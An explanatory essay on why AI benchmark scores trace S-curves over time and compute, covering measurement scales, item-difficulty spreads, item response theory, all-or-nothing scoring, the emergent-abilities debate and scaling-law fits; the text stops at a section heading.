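# Why AI benchmark scores follow S-curves, and what the curves say about capability

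## Percentages, counts and S-curves

Researchers use AI benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks report the percentage of items each model got right. When people plot the best percentages against time, the points tend to form an S-curve, staying low at first, then climbing steeply, then levelling off at or somewhat below 100. A percentage has to flatten near 100 even if the technology keeps improving. Commentators take the flattening as a sign that the technology is nearing its limits, which is sometimes true, and much of the difficulty in reading these charts is telling which of the two is happening.

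### Benchmarks and frontier scores

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which to purchase. In the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a more formal version, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Everyone trained on the same public data, and a referee scored every entry by the same rule. Laboratories could then measure their progress every hour instead of twice a year.

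Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods and takes to represent some task or ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses nearly the same definition but includes tests in which people interact with the model. People who use a benchmark believe that it represents an ability, and Raji and colleagues think this belief often goes further than the data justify. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers came to treat high scores on these as progress in vision or language understanding in general, although in Raji and colleagues' view such collections look more like convenience samples than a systematic survey of either ability.

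The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score any model has reached by a given date. The usual chart plots the scores of many models on the same items by release date, with a line that rises only when a new model beats the record. This line is a series of steps, and people fit a smooth S-curve to it by eye or with software. The line never falls, because a model that scores below the record doesn't change it. A long flat stretch can mean that models stopped improving on the test or that nobody tested the newer ones.

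### What kind of number is a score?

Whether a bend in such a line means anything depends on the type of scale on the vertical axis. The standard terms for these types come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record.

An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the size of the gap has no meaning. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of third. Any transformation that preserves order, such as squaring positive numbers, leaves an ordinal scale equally valid. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is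 as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. An interval scale stays valid only if we multiply by a positive constant or add a constant, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Weight, length and counting are ratio scales, and Stevens put counting foremost among them.

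We can only say that progress is speeding up or slowing down if we measure it on at least an interval scale, where equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. Otherwise the slope of a line through the scores has no fixed meaning, and someone could bend the line upwards or downwards by relabelling the axis.

Stevens seems to have given two answers about which type of scale a percentage correct belongs to. His 1959 table of examples, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "raw scores" as ordinal and counts as ratio, yet a raw score on a test is usually a count of right answers. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that the scale type depends on the question someone asks of the data. Their example is a raffle at a reception where the organisers handed out tickets numbered from 1 at the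 door. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked it against her own, using the number as a label, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count.

As a record of items solved, a benchmark percentage is a ratio scale, since zero means none and 40 percent is twice as many items as 20 percent. As a measure of ability, it can rank models but, without further argument, do little else, because the gaps and ratios between scores depend on which items the test includes. Suppose three models solve 20, 40 and 60 items out of 100, and each stronger model solves everything the weaker ones do. The gaps are equal. If the test's makers had left out 15 of the items that only the best model solves, the counts would be 20, 40 and 45 out of 85, and the second gap would be a quarter of the first. If they had instead left out 15 items that all three models solve, the counts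 would be 5, 25 and 45, and the middle model would have five times the score of the weakest one instead of twice. The ranking is the same in all three versions of the test.

### Transistors

A chart of transistors per microprocessor makes a useful comparison, since it too follows the best of a technology over decades. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots figures collected by the computational scientist Karl Rupp, taking the highest count on any chip of each year. That is close to a frontier line, though strictly a frontier would take the highest count to date. The same publisher's short commentary, *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, gives 2,308 transistors for 1971 and 58.2 billion for 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. (The commentary calls these averages; the notes to the data say highest.)

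The transistor count has a unit (one transistor), a true zero, and no maximum built into the scale. Over those fifty years it doubled between 24 and 25 times. A benchmark score that starts at 1 percent can double only six times, to 64 percent, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100 percent.

If the transistor line bends, something has changed in the chip industry. Perhaps the components can't shrink further, the factories cost too much, or designers have found a better use for their effort. We can't infer a similar change in AI when a frontier score bends near 100, because the scale itself limits the gains. At 90 percent, the next model can gain at most 10 points, however good it is. A benchmark that has been gaining 20 points a year can do so for at most five years, even starting from zero. Any line that never falls and never passes a fixed height must eventually gain less and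 less, whether the models behind it are stagnating, improving steadily or improving faster every year.

Transistor counts, like percentages, can be mistaken for a measure of something else. A chip with twice the transistors doesn't necessarily run a program twice as fast, so reading the chart as a history of computing power involves the same leap as reading a test score as ability. The chart's advantage over a chart of percentages is just that counting doesn't itself bend the line.

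### Where S-curves come from

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again towards an upper limit. The commonest formula for one is the logistic function,

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which runs from 0 to 1 as x runs from very negative to very positive. At x = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 it gives about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Equal steps of 2 along the bottom therefore produce gains of roughly 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the slow finish mirrors the slow start.

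At least three quite different processes produce curves of this family, and a flat top means something different in each.

One cause of S-curves is a scale with a minimum and a maximum. If a class takes the same spelling test every month for two years, the average score rises slowly, then faster, and levels off as the pupils learn to spell nearly every word on the test. They may still be learning as fast as before, from books with words that the test doesn't include.

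A curve can also flatten because a technology reaches a limit. Propeller aircraft got faster for decades and then gained little more speed, because propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Speed in kilometres per hour has no ceiling, so the flattening came from the aircraft rather than the scale. The limit can also be economic, when the next improvement is possible but nobody will pay for it.

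Adoption through a population is the simplest example of an S-curve. If people buy refrigerators by copying neighbours who own one, the number of new owners each year is proportional to the number of households that have a refrigerator multiplied by the number that don't. That product is small at the beginning, when there are few owners to copy, and small again at the end, when most households already have one. The result is exactly a logistic curve. The vertical axis is a percentage here too, but that causes no problem because the chart is meant to show the share of households with a refrigerator.

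When a benchmark curve levels off close to the test's ceiling, the spelling test is more likely to be the right comparison than the aircraft, which people often use. Both can apply at once.

### The argument in outline

The case for expecting S-curves from benchmarks, whatever the underlying ability is doing, fits in three premises.

1. A score has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest values that the test can register in practice.
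2. Test-makers release a benchmark when the best current models score near its floor.
3. Models then go on improving until the best of them come near the ceiling.

It follows, more or less, that the line of frontier scores is flat at both ends and climbs in between.

The premises explain the flat top of the S-curve better than its slow start. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten once models get close. The premises also guarantee that scores start low, but the first model released after the test could still jump straight to 40 percent. The start is slow only if models near the floor can improve a good deal before they solve many more items. This slow start is easiest to see when someone runs models that predate the test.

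Scores are bounded by definition, but where the bounds lie is an empirical question. Guessing among four options raises the floor to about 25 percent, and wrong answer keys can lower the ceiling below 100. The timing of test releases depends on how people behave, so claims about it need a record of first scores as evidence. The premise that models improve needs the most care. If the rising percentage is the only evidence for it, the argument is circular, and the rise might partly reflect models having seen the answers in training. Some of the evidence has to come from measures other than the score.

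Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which they define as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models" close to the test's ceiling. They judged 29 of the 60 saturated, with older tests more often affected. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a test of that size. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they calculate the noise using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. This choice can change a test's result greatly. A 1,000-item test with a best score of 95 percent and a fifth-best of 93 gets 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the band they call high saturation. With the full 1,000 items in the formula, it gets 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice across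 their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The finding that older tests saturate more therefore looks more reliable than the finding that about half of all tests are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores cluster well below the ceiling. Either current models can't solve the remaining items, or the test is too noisy to show that they can. We would expect a real limit on the technology to produce this pattern, though they note that a new kind of model can end the stagnation. Their index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation by itself, because it measures only how tightly the top scores cluster and uses the highest score anyone has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling.

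Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that scores follow a logistic curve, because many bounded curves have other shapes. A frontier score could rise 10 points a year for ten years and then stop at 100 percent. Models could also halve their remaining errors every year, scoring 50, 75 and then 87.5 percent, so that gains shrink from the beginning and there is no slow start. On a test that is half school arithmetic and half research problems, scores might rise to 50 percent, stay there for years and then rise again. During the plateau, they would look like a finished S-curve. The premises also don't require the approach to the ceiling to mirror the rise from the floor. The shape depends on how fast the models improve and on how the test's items are spread from easy to hard.

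## How the spread of question difficulty produces an S-curve

We can see how the questions affect a benchmark's curve by holding the models' rate of improvement fixed and changing only the test. We begin with a case that leaves out luck.

### Scores without luck

*Item Response Theory* (Verhelst, 2004) introduces its subject, the branch of statistics that infers ability from answers to individual questions, with a scheme by the social scientist Louis Guttman. Guttman placed people and questions on the same line, people by their ability and questions by their difficulty. In his scheme, people always answer the questions below their own position correctly and always fail the ones above it.

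A three-question test can then have only four results: no right answers, the easiest question only, the two easiest, or all three. Someone who solved the hardest question and failed the easiest would refute the scheme. With ten questions, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers fit the scheme, and Verhelst remarks that real data almost always violate it.

The scheme is still useful, because it makes a score very easy to calculate. If an AI model solves every item easier than its ability and no others, its score is the share of items that lie below its ability. Write F(x) for the share of items with a difficulty below x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of difficulty. Then

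score = F(ability).

When ability rises a little, the score rises by the share of items in the gap that the model has just crossed. The curve is steep where many items have similar difficulties and flat where there are few. If a(t) is the ability of the best model at time t, and f(x) is the density of items at difficulty x, the score grows at the rate

f(a(t)) × a′(t).

The first factor describes the test and the second describes the models. If either is close to zero, the curve goes flat.

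### A bell-shaped test

Suppose the difficulties on a test follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, so that about two-thirds of the items lie between 8 and 12. The best model starts with an ability of 6 and gains one unit a year. (We are simply assuming that the units are meaningful here. Guttman's scheme needs only the order of models and items.)

At the start, the model is two standard deviations below the average item, and about 2 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. Its yearly scores are 2, 7, 16, 31, 50, 69, 84, 93 and 98 percent, so the yearly gains are about 4, 9, 15, 19, 19, 15, 9 and 4 points. Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the gains in score grow and then shrink because most items are of middling difficulty. Between the third and fourth years, ability goes from 9 to 10, and 19 percent of the items have difficulties in that range. Only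 4 percent have difficulties between 13 and 14, the range that ability covers between the seventh and eighth years.

This curve is nearly identical to a logistic function. A logistic curve with the same midpoint and a steepness of 1.7 divided by the standard deviation gives 3, 7, 15, 30, 50, 70, 85, 93 and 97 percent, all within about one percentage point of this curve. *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) notes that the sigmoid formulas in common use are also hard to tell apart, and that people prefer the logistic partly because its algebra is simple.

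If we halve the standard deviation to 1 and keep the models the same, scores climb from 16 to 84 percent in two years instead of four. The curve now looks like a sudden breakthrough, with scores rising from 2 to 84 percent in three years.

### Adding luck

Real models sometimes miss easy questions and solve hard ones. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Two questions that are equally hard for most models may also differ in difficulty for a particular model if its training covered one topic better than the other.

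Verhelst explains that the usual remedy is to replace Guttman's sudden jump from never to always with a chance of success that rises smoothly with ability. An item's difficulty is the ability at which the chance is one half, and its discrimination is how steeply the chance rises around that point. A model's expected score is the sum of its chances on all the items. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives the example of a test-taker whose chances on a four-item test are 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, for an expected score of 2.61. This is the average score the test-taker would get over many sittings.

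Luck makes the curve wider. A weak model that would have scored nearly zero without luck gets a few items right that are too hard for it, which raises scores near the bottom. A strong model misses a few items it should have solved, which lowers scores near the top. The middle of the curve stays where it was.

We can calculate how much wider. Suppose luck adds a random amount to a model's ability on each item, with a bell-shaped distribution of standard deviation s. The model solves the item if ability plus luck exceeds difficulty, or equivalently if ability exceeds difficulty minus luck. If luck and difficulty are independent, and the difficulties are bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, then difficulty minus luck is also bell-shaped, with standard deviation

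√(σ² + s²).

With σ = 2 and s = 1.5, this comes to 2.5, and the score takes five years instead of four to rise from 16 to 84 percent.

The formula also covers a test on which every item is equally hard (σ = 0). Scores on such a test would jump from 0 to 100 percent in a single step if luck played no part, but luck spreads the jump into an S-curve of width s. An exercise in *The Basics of Item Response Theory* shows this with five identical items, whose combined curve looks just like the curve for one. So an S-curve doesn't prove that a test's items differ in difficulty. A width of 2.5 could come entirely from the spread of the items, entirely from luck, or from both. These cases can't be told apart from total scores, but they could be from item-by-item results, since identical items should all have about the same success rate.

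### Same models, different items

The table gives the scores of the same series of models on five imaginary tests. The first three are the tests above with bell-shaped spreads of difficulty. On the fourth, difficulties are evenly spread from 7 to 13. On the fifth, half of the items cluster around 8 and half around 12, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. Only the third test includes luck.

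| Year | Ability | Bell, SD 2 | Bell, SD 1 | Bell, SD 2, with luck | Even spread | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 21 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 9 | 31 | 16 | 34 | 33 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 11 | 69 | 84 | 66 | 67 | 51 |
| 6 | 12 | 84 | 98 | 79 | 83 | 75 |
| 7 | 13 | 93 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 99 |
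| 8 | 14 | 98 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The test with evenly spread difficulties gives a straight line with a corner at each end. If luck also affects the answers, the corners become round. In another exercise from *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, ten questions with difficulties evenly spaced from −3 to 1.5 produce a curve that is nearly straight from −3 to 1, while ten questions with difficulties bunched between −0.8 and 0.8 produce a clear S.

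Scores on the test with two clusters stall at about 50 percent because, for two years, the models pass through a range of ability where the test has almost no items. The earlier test of school arithmetic and research problems showed a similar stall. The textbook also describes this shape, as a curve with "a small plateau before increasing again".

Every test in the table flattens at the ceiling, whatever its items. At least while ability rises steadily, the items determine where the curve is steepest, how steep it gets, and whether it stalls on the way up. No set of items can make a test sensitive at every level of ability, because the gains add up to at most 100 points. A test whose score rises 34 points over one unit of ability near its middle has few points left to separate models far above or below that level.

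### A stall in real scores

We can build something like the two-cluster test from published results. The research organisation Epoch AI lists scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for a difficult American school mathematics contest. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on the contest problems. On a test that weighted the two sets equally, it would have scored about 46 percent.

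By July 2024, the best contest score on Epoch AI's list was 10 percent. If we assume later models did only as well as GPT-4 on the arithmetic, the record on the combined test would have been about 51 percent, a gain of five points in sixteen months. Then OpenAI released its o1 models, which reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini scored 47 percent on the contest problems in September 2024, and o1 scored 73 percent in December. The combined record would have risen to about 70 and then 82 percent.

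Much of this stall comes from the lack of problems between school arithmetic and contest mathematics in difficulty. But the models' rate of improvement also varied. Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it infers from many benchmarks. The best score on that index rose by only about 4 points from March 2023 to June 2024, and then by 11 in the next six months. The index includes the contest problems, so this isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that both factors in the growth formula were small during the stall, because there were few items at that level of difficulty and the models were improving slowly.

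### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark in its index, which allows a comparison of real tests that differ mainly in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

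The example on that page compares WeirdML, on which models write programs that learn from unusual datasets, with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI therefore looks harder than WeirdML if the weaker model is used to compare them, and easier if the stronger one is.

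To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model must improve by 2 ln 4 divided by the slope, or about 2.77/α, which we get by solving the formula for both scores and subtracting. That is about 35 index points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, an average rise of roughly 10 points a year. At that pace, going from 20 to 80 percent would take nearly three and a half years on WeirdML and about sixteen months on ARC-AGI, even though the same models take both tests.

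According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a steep curve suggests that a benchmark will saturate quickly, while a shallow one can distinguish models over a wider range. This makes a benchmark with a shallow curve better for following progress over several years, though one with a steep curve is better for comparing two models close to its difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, says that the slope parameter "controls the spread in difficulty" of a benchmark's tasks, with a steeper slope meaning a narrower spread. The paper derives the S-curve differently. It assumes that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability until a test becomes too easy, and then rounds off the corners. This amounts to a test whose questions are evenly spread in difficulty, with some luck added.

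A bell curve's steepness is about 1.7 divided by its standard deviation, so the two slopes correspond to spreads of about 21 index points for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI. These are better read as rough upper limits, because Ho and colleagues fit their curves to average scores, not to results on single items, so their slopes can't be used to separate spread from luck. A test can also have a shallow slope because it needs skills that the general index measures poorly, so that models with the same index score perform differently on it. The scoring rule also affects the slope. WeirdML reports an average accuracy, which can give a model partial credit on a task, whereas all-or-nothing marking of tasks with many steps tends to make curves steeper.

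### Farms instead of questions

Economists used the same mathematics decades ago to explain why farmers and firms take years to adopt a useful machine. In the earlier example of refrigerators, an S-curve arose because people copied their neighbours. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) describes a model that produces an S-curve without copying, in which everybody knows about the new machine from the start. David wrote up the model in 1969 in *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*, which a journal first published in 2025.

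David had been studying the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. The machine saved labour at harvest but cost the same whatever the size of the farm, so it paid only for farmers with enough acres of grain. As wages rose relative to the cost of the machine, and as the machine got better, the break-even acreage fell and smaller farms began to buy. At any moment, the share of farms with a reaper is the share above the break-even size,

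D = 1 − F(z*),

where z* is the break-even acreage and F is the cumulative distribution of farm sizes. This is the benchmark formula turned round. Farms take the place of items, with the large farms as the easy ones, and the falling break-even size takes the place of rising ability.

David then chose a particular distribution of sizes, one in which the logarithms of the acreages follow a logistic curve with steepness γ. He let the break-even size fall by a constant percentage each year, at rate λ. With acreage measured in units of the median farm, the result is

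ln(D/(1 − D)) = γλt − γ ln z*(0).

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. When it rises in a straight line, D follows a logistic curve exactly. The curve's steepness is γλ, the product of how tightly the farm sizes cluster and how fast the threshold moves. A steep adoption curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the machine was especially profitable, as economists had assumed. Similarly, the steepness of a benchmark's curve over time equals the benchmark's slope multiplied by the models' yearly gain in ability.

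This account depends on the differences between farms. David notes that if all firms were identical, they would all adopt on the same date, just as scores on a test of identical items would jump from 0 to 100 percent without luck. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, also observes that economists often attribute slow adoption to differences among potential adopters. Pooling different groups stretches the curve further. David points out that hybrid corn's adoption would look much slower across all the American states together than within many individual states, since some regions started years after others. For the same reason, a benchmark that averages easy and hard subjects has a wider curve than the separate subjects.

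Other work on adoption uses the same formula without explaining it by differences between buyers. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, modelled how new technologies replace old ones. They assumed that the market as a whole follows the growth rule from the refrigerator example, and reported that the resulting curve fitted data on many substitutions "remarkably well". Spinrad, in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, later wrote that substitution was well established but the theoretical basis for its logistic form was not. David notes that two proposed mechanisms, copying and falling thresholds, can produce the same logistic curve, so we can't tell from a good fit which one was at work.

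The comparison with farms is limited because a benchmark's designers choose its distribution of question difficulty. The sizes of farms in the Midwest were a fact about the region, which an economist could look up in a census and use to test the explanation.

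## All-or-nothing scoring and curves drawn against training compute

A benchmark curve can also be steep because of how the test is scored. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer, so gradual improvement on the parts of a task appears in the score late and all at once.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an item takes T steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, the model solves the item with probability

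p^T.

The table gives the result in percent for items of different lengths.

| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| 95 | 95 | 77 | 36 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | 95 | 82 | 37 |
| 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 98 | 90 |

On the 20-step items, models that get 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 percent of steps right score 12, 36, 82 and 98 percent. If each correct step earned a mark, all four models would score at least 90 percent, and the test would look nearly saturated. Improving from 50 to 80 percent per step adds one point to the all-or-nothing score, though it accounts for most of the improvement that step-by-step marking would show.

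How much all-or-nothing scoring steepens a curve depends on the horizontal axis. If the chance of getting one step right is a logistic function of ability, a single-step item goes from 20 to 80 percent over 2.77 units of ability, and a 20-step item does so over 2.01 units. Adding more steps never brings this below about 1.98. Going from one step to 20 also moves the midpoint up by 3.3 units. Long chains therefore mainly delay the climb, and narrow it by a little over a quarter. Scores can stay near zero for a long stretch with little sign that the climb is coming.

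### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from small models could not predict such abilities. Its charts plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. On three-digit addition and similar sums, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer scored no better than chance,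 and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that exact matching on long answers might make many small gains look like a jump. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right, and because it didn't explain why the intermediate steps also improved suddenly.

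Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the scoring rule a much larger role in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They used the p^T model, with one step for each token (a word or piece of a word, or here a digit) in the answer. They then had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs.

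They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes exactly right. A short test can easily miss these successes. A model that gets 76 percent of steps right solves 0.4 percent of 20-step items, and it would score zero on a test of 100 such items about two-thirds of the time.

In a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice. This figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all the tasks used those rules. Their experiment with Google's LaMDA models is better evidence, because it kept the tasks and the models the same. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to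 the options.

The p^T model doesn't explain those multiple-choice jumps, since choosing an option isn't a chain of steps. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. If there are two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 49 to 51 percent, its score on that item goes from 0 to 1. But the total jumps only if many items cross this threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

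Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) returned to multiple choice in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that forecasts fail partly because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to a few specific wrong options, and that probability changes with scale too. Predicting the probability of the right answer may therefore not be enough to predict the score.

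Some sudden changes don't depend on the scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a language model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists cases in which training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that their paper should not be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

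Even where the scoring rule explains a jump, the jump still matters to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, so it is useful to be able to predict it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports some success in doing this with small models given extra training on the task. On MMLU and on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, the method predicted the point of emergence using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge, but on two other tests it needed models trained with about half.

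### From training compute to accuracy

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the p^T model into a formula for accuracy as a function of compute. The paper is mainly about which measures of AI have an upper bound, but the derivation also gives a reason to expect S-curves.

It starts from the training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Across many model sizes, loss falls as a power of compute C towards a minimum that no model can beat, because text is partly unpredictable. Fogelson and colleagues leave out that minimum (the irreducible loss) and write

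L = A × C^(−α),

where A and α are constants. The typical probability of a correct token is then e^(−L). If an answer needs T independent tokens, its probability is e^(−L) multiplied by itself T times, so

accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α)).

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve. It is steepest at 37 percent and approaches the top much more slowly than it leaves the bottom. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155 for α. With that value, going from 10 to 50 percent takes about 2,300 times as much compute, and going from 50 to 90 percent takes another 190,000 times as much. On a logistic curve the two factors would be equal. Near the top, halving the errors means halving the loss, which takes roughly 90 times the compute by Fogelson and colleagues' estimate.

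In this formula, the curve's steepness depends only on α, not on the number of steps T. A larger T, like a larger A, slides the curve to the right along the log-compute axis without changing its shape.

### Testing the assumptions

Steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged when they used the same formula. Some items are harder than others at every step. Suppose a model averages 95 percent per step over a set of 20-step items. If all the items are equally hard, it scores 36 percent. If it gets 90 percent of steps right on half of them and every step right on the other half, it scores 56 percent. Like any spread in difficulty, this variation makes scores climb more gradually. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also score higher than the formula predicts, since a wrong step would no longer spoil the answer.

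The irreducible loss isn't negligible for ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues use

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

and at 10^25 operations the first term is only about 0.14, a twelfth of the constant. If we kept the constant, no model could ever have a realistic chance of producing a 20-token answer exactly. Dropping it makes sense for a sum, which has one right answer, whereas a sentence in a novel could continue in many ways. But the formula then describes the loss on the test's answers, and there is no guarantee that this falls with the same exponent as the loss on general text.

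*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by fitting the constants separately for each benchmark. Its formula, −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α, is the same as Fogelson and colleagues' with T absorbed into A. The researchers chose it because it matched the data. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks, rescaling the multiple-choice scores to remove the effect of guessing.

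They fitted the curve to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend once, was off by 2.5 points on average, though it was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks.

These results support the curve more than the explanation that a model must get every step right. Several of the 12 benchmarks are multiple choice, which doesn't require a chain of correct tokens, and the formula fits them about as well as the others. Krajewski and colleagues also left scores less than 5 points above chance out of the fit because those were noisy. Their test therefore provides little evidence about the flat stretch at the bottom of the curve, which was the subject of the dispute over emergence.

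### Thousands of models by other developers

Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way. Models from different developers vary much more, and researchers have usually fitted their scores with a logistic curve. According to Fogelson and colleagues, Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) fitted logistic curves to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores as a function of compute. Gundlach and colleagues reused Owen's data to fit MMLU scores against estimated loss, and their curve levelled off at 80 percent. No model in that dataset had scored higher, so the plateau may only reflect which models were available.

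Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve in log compute with an adjustable floor and ceiling. The curve tracks the 98th percentile of scores at each amount of compute, rather than the average, and is meant to show what developers can achieve with good further training.

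To test the curve, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each of the first three, and checked the result against the next. If the fit were perfect, 98 percent of the later models would fall on or below the line. The actual share differed from that by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute. (These are errors in the share of models below the line, not in their scores.)

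Knowing the compute helps, but the results are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve. A staircase, with one constant score for each range of compute, had an error of 2.8 points. On the study's other measure, which penalises the line for being too high or too low, the staircase and the logistic curve scored almost the same. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a Gompertz curve. They also tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the figures don't show how well the curve extrapolates to larger models.

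The line stayed within 2 points of its target on four of the six benchmarks. It failed most clearly on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where newer models scored above it more often than they should have. The horizontal axis shows only the compute used for a model's initial training. Better data or better methods of further training can raise scores without increasing that compute, and in mathematics they apparently did.

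### Compute, log compute and time

The same results can look quite different depending on whether the horizontal axis shows compute, the logarithm of compute or the date.

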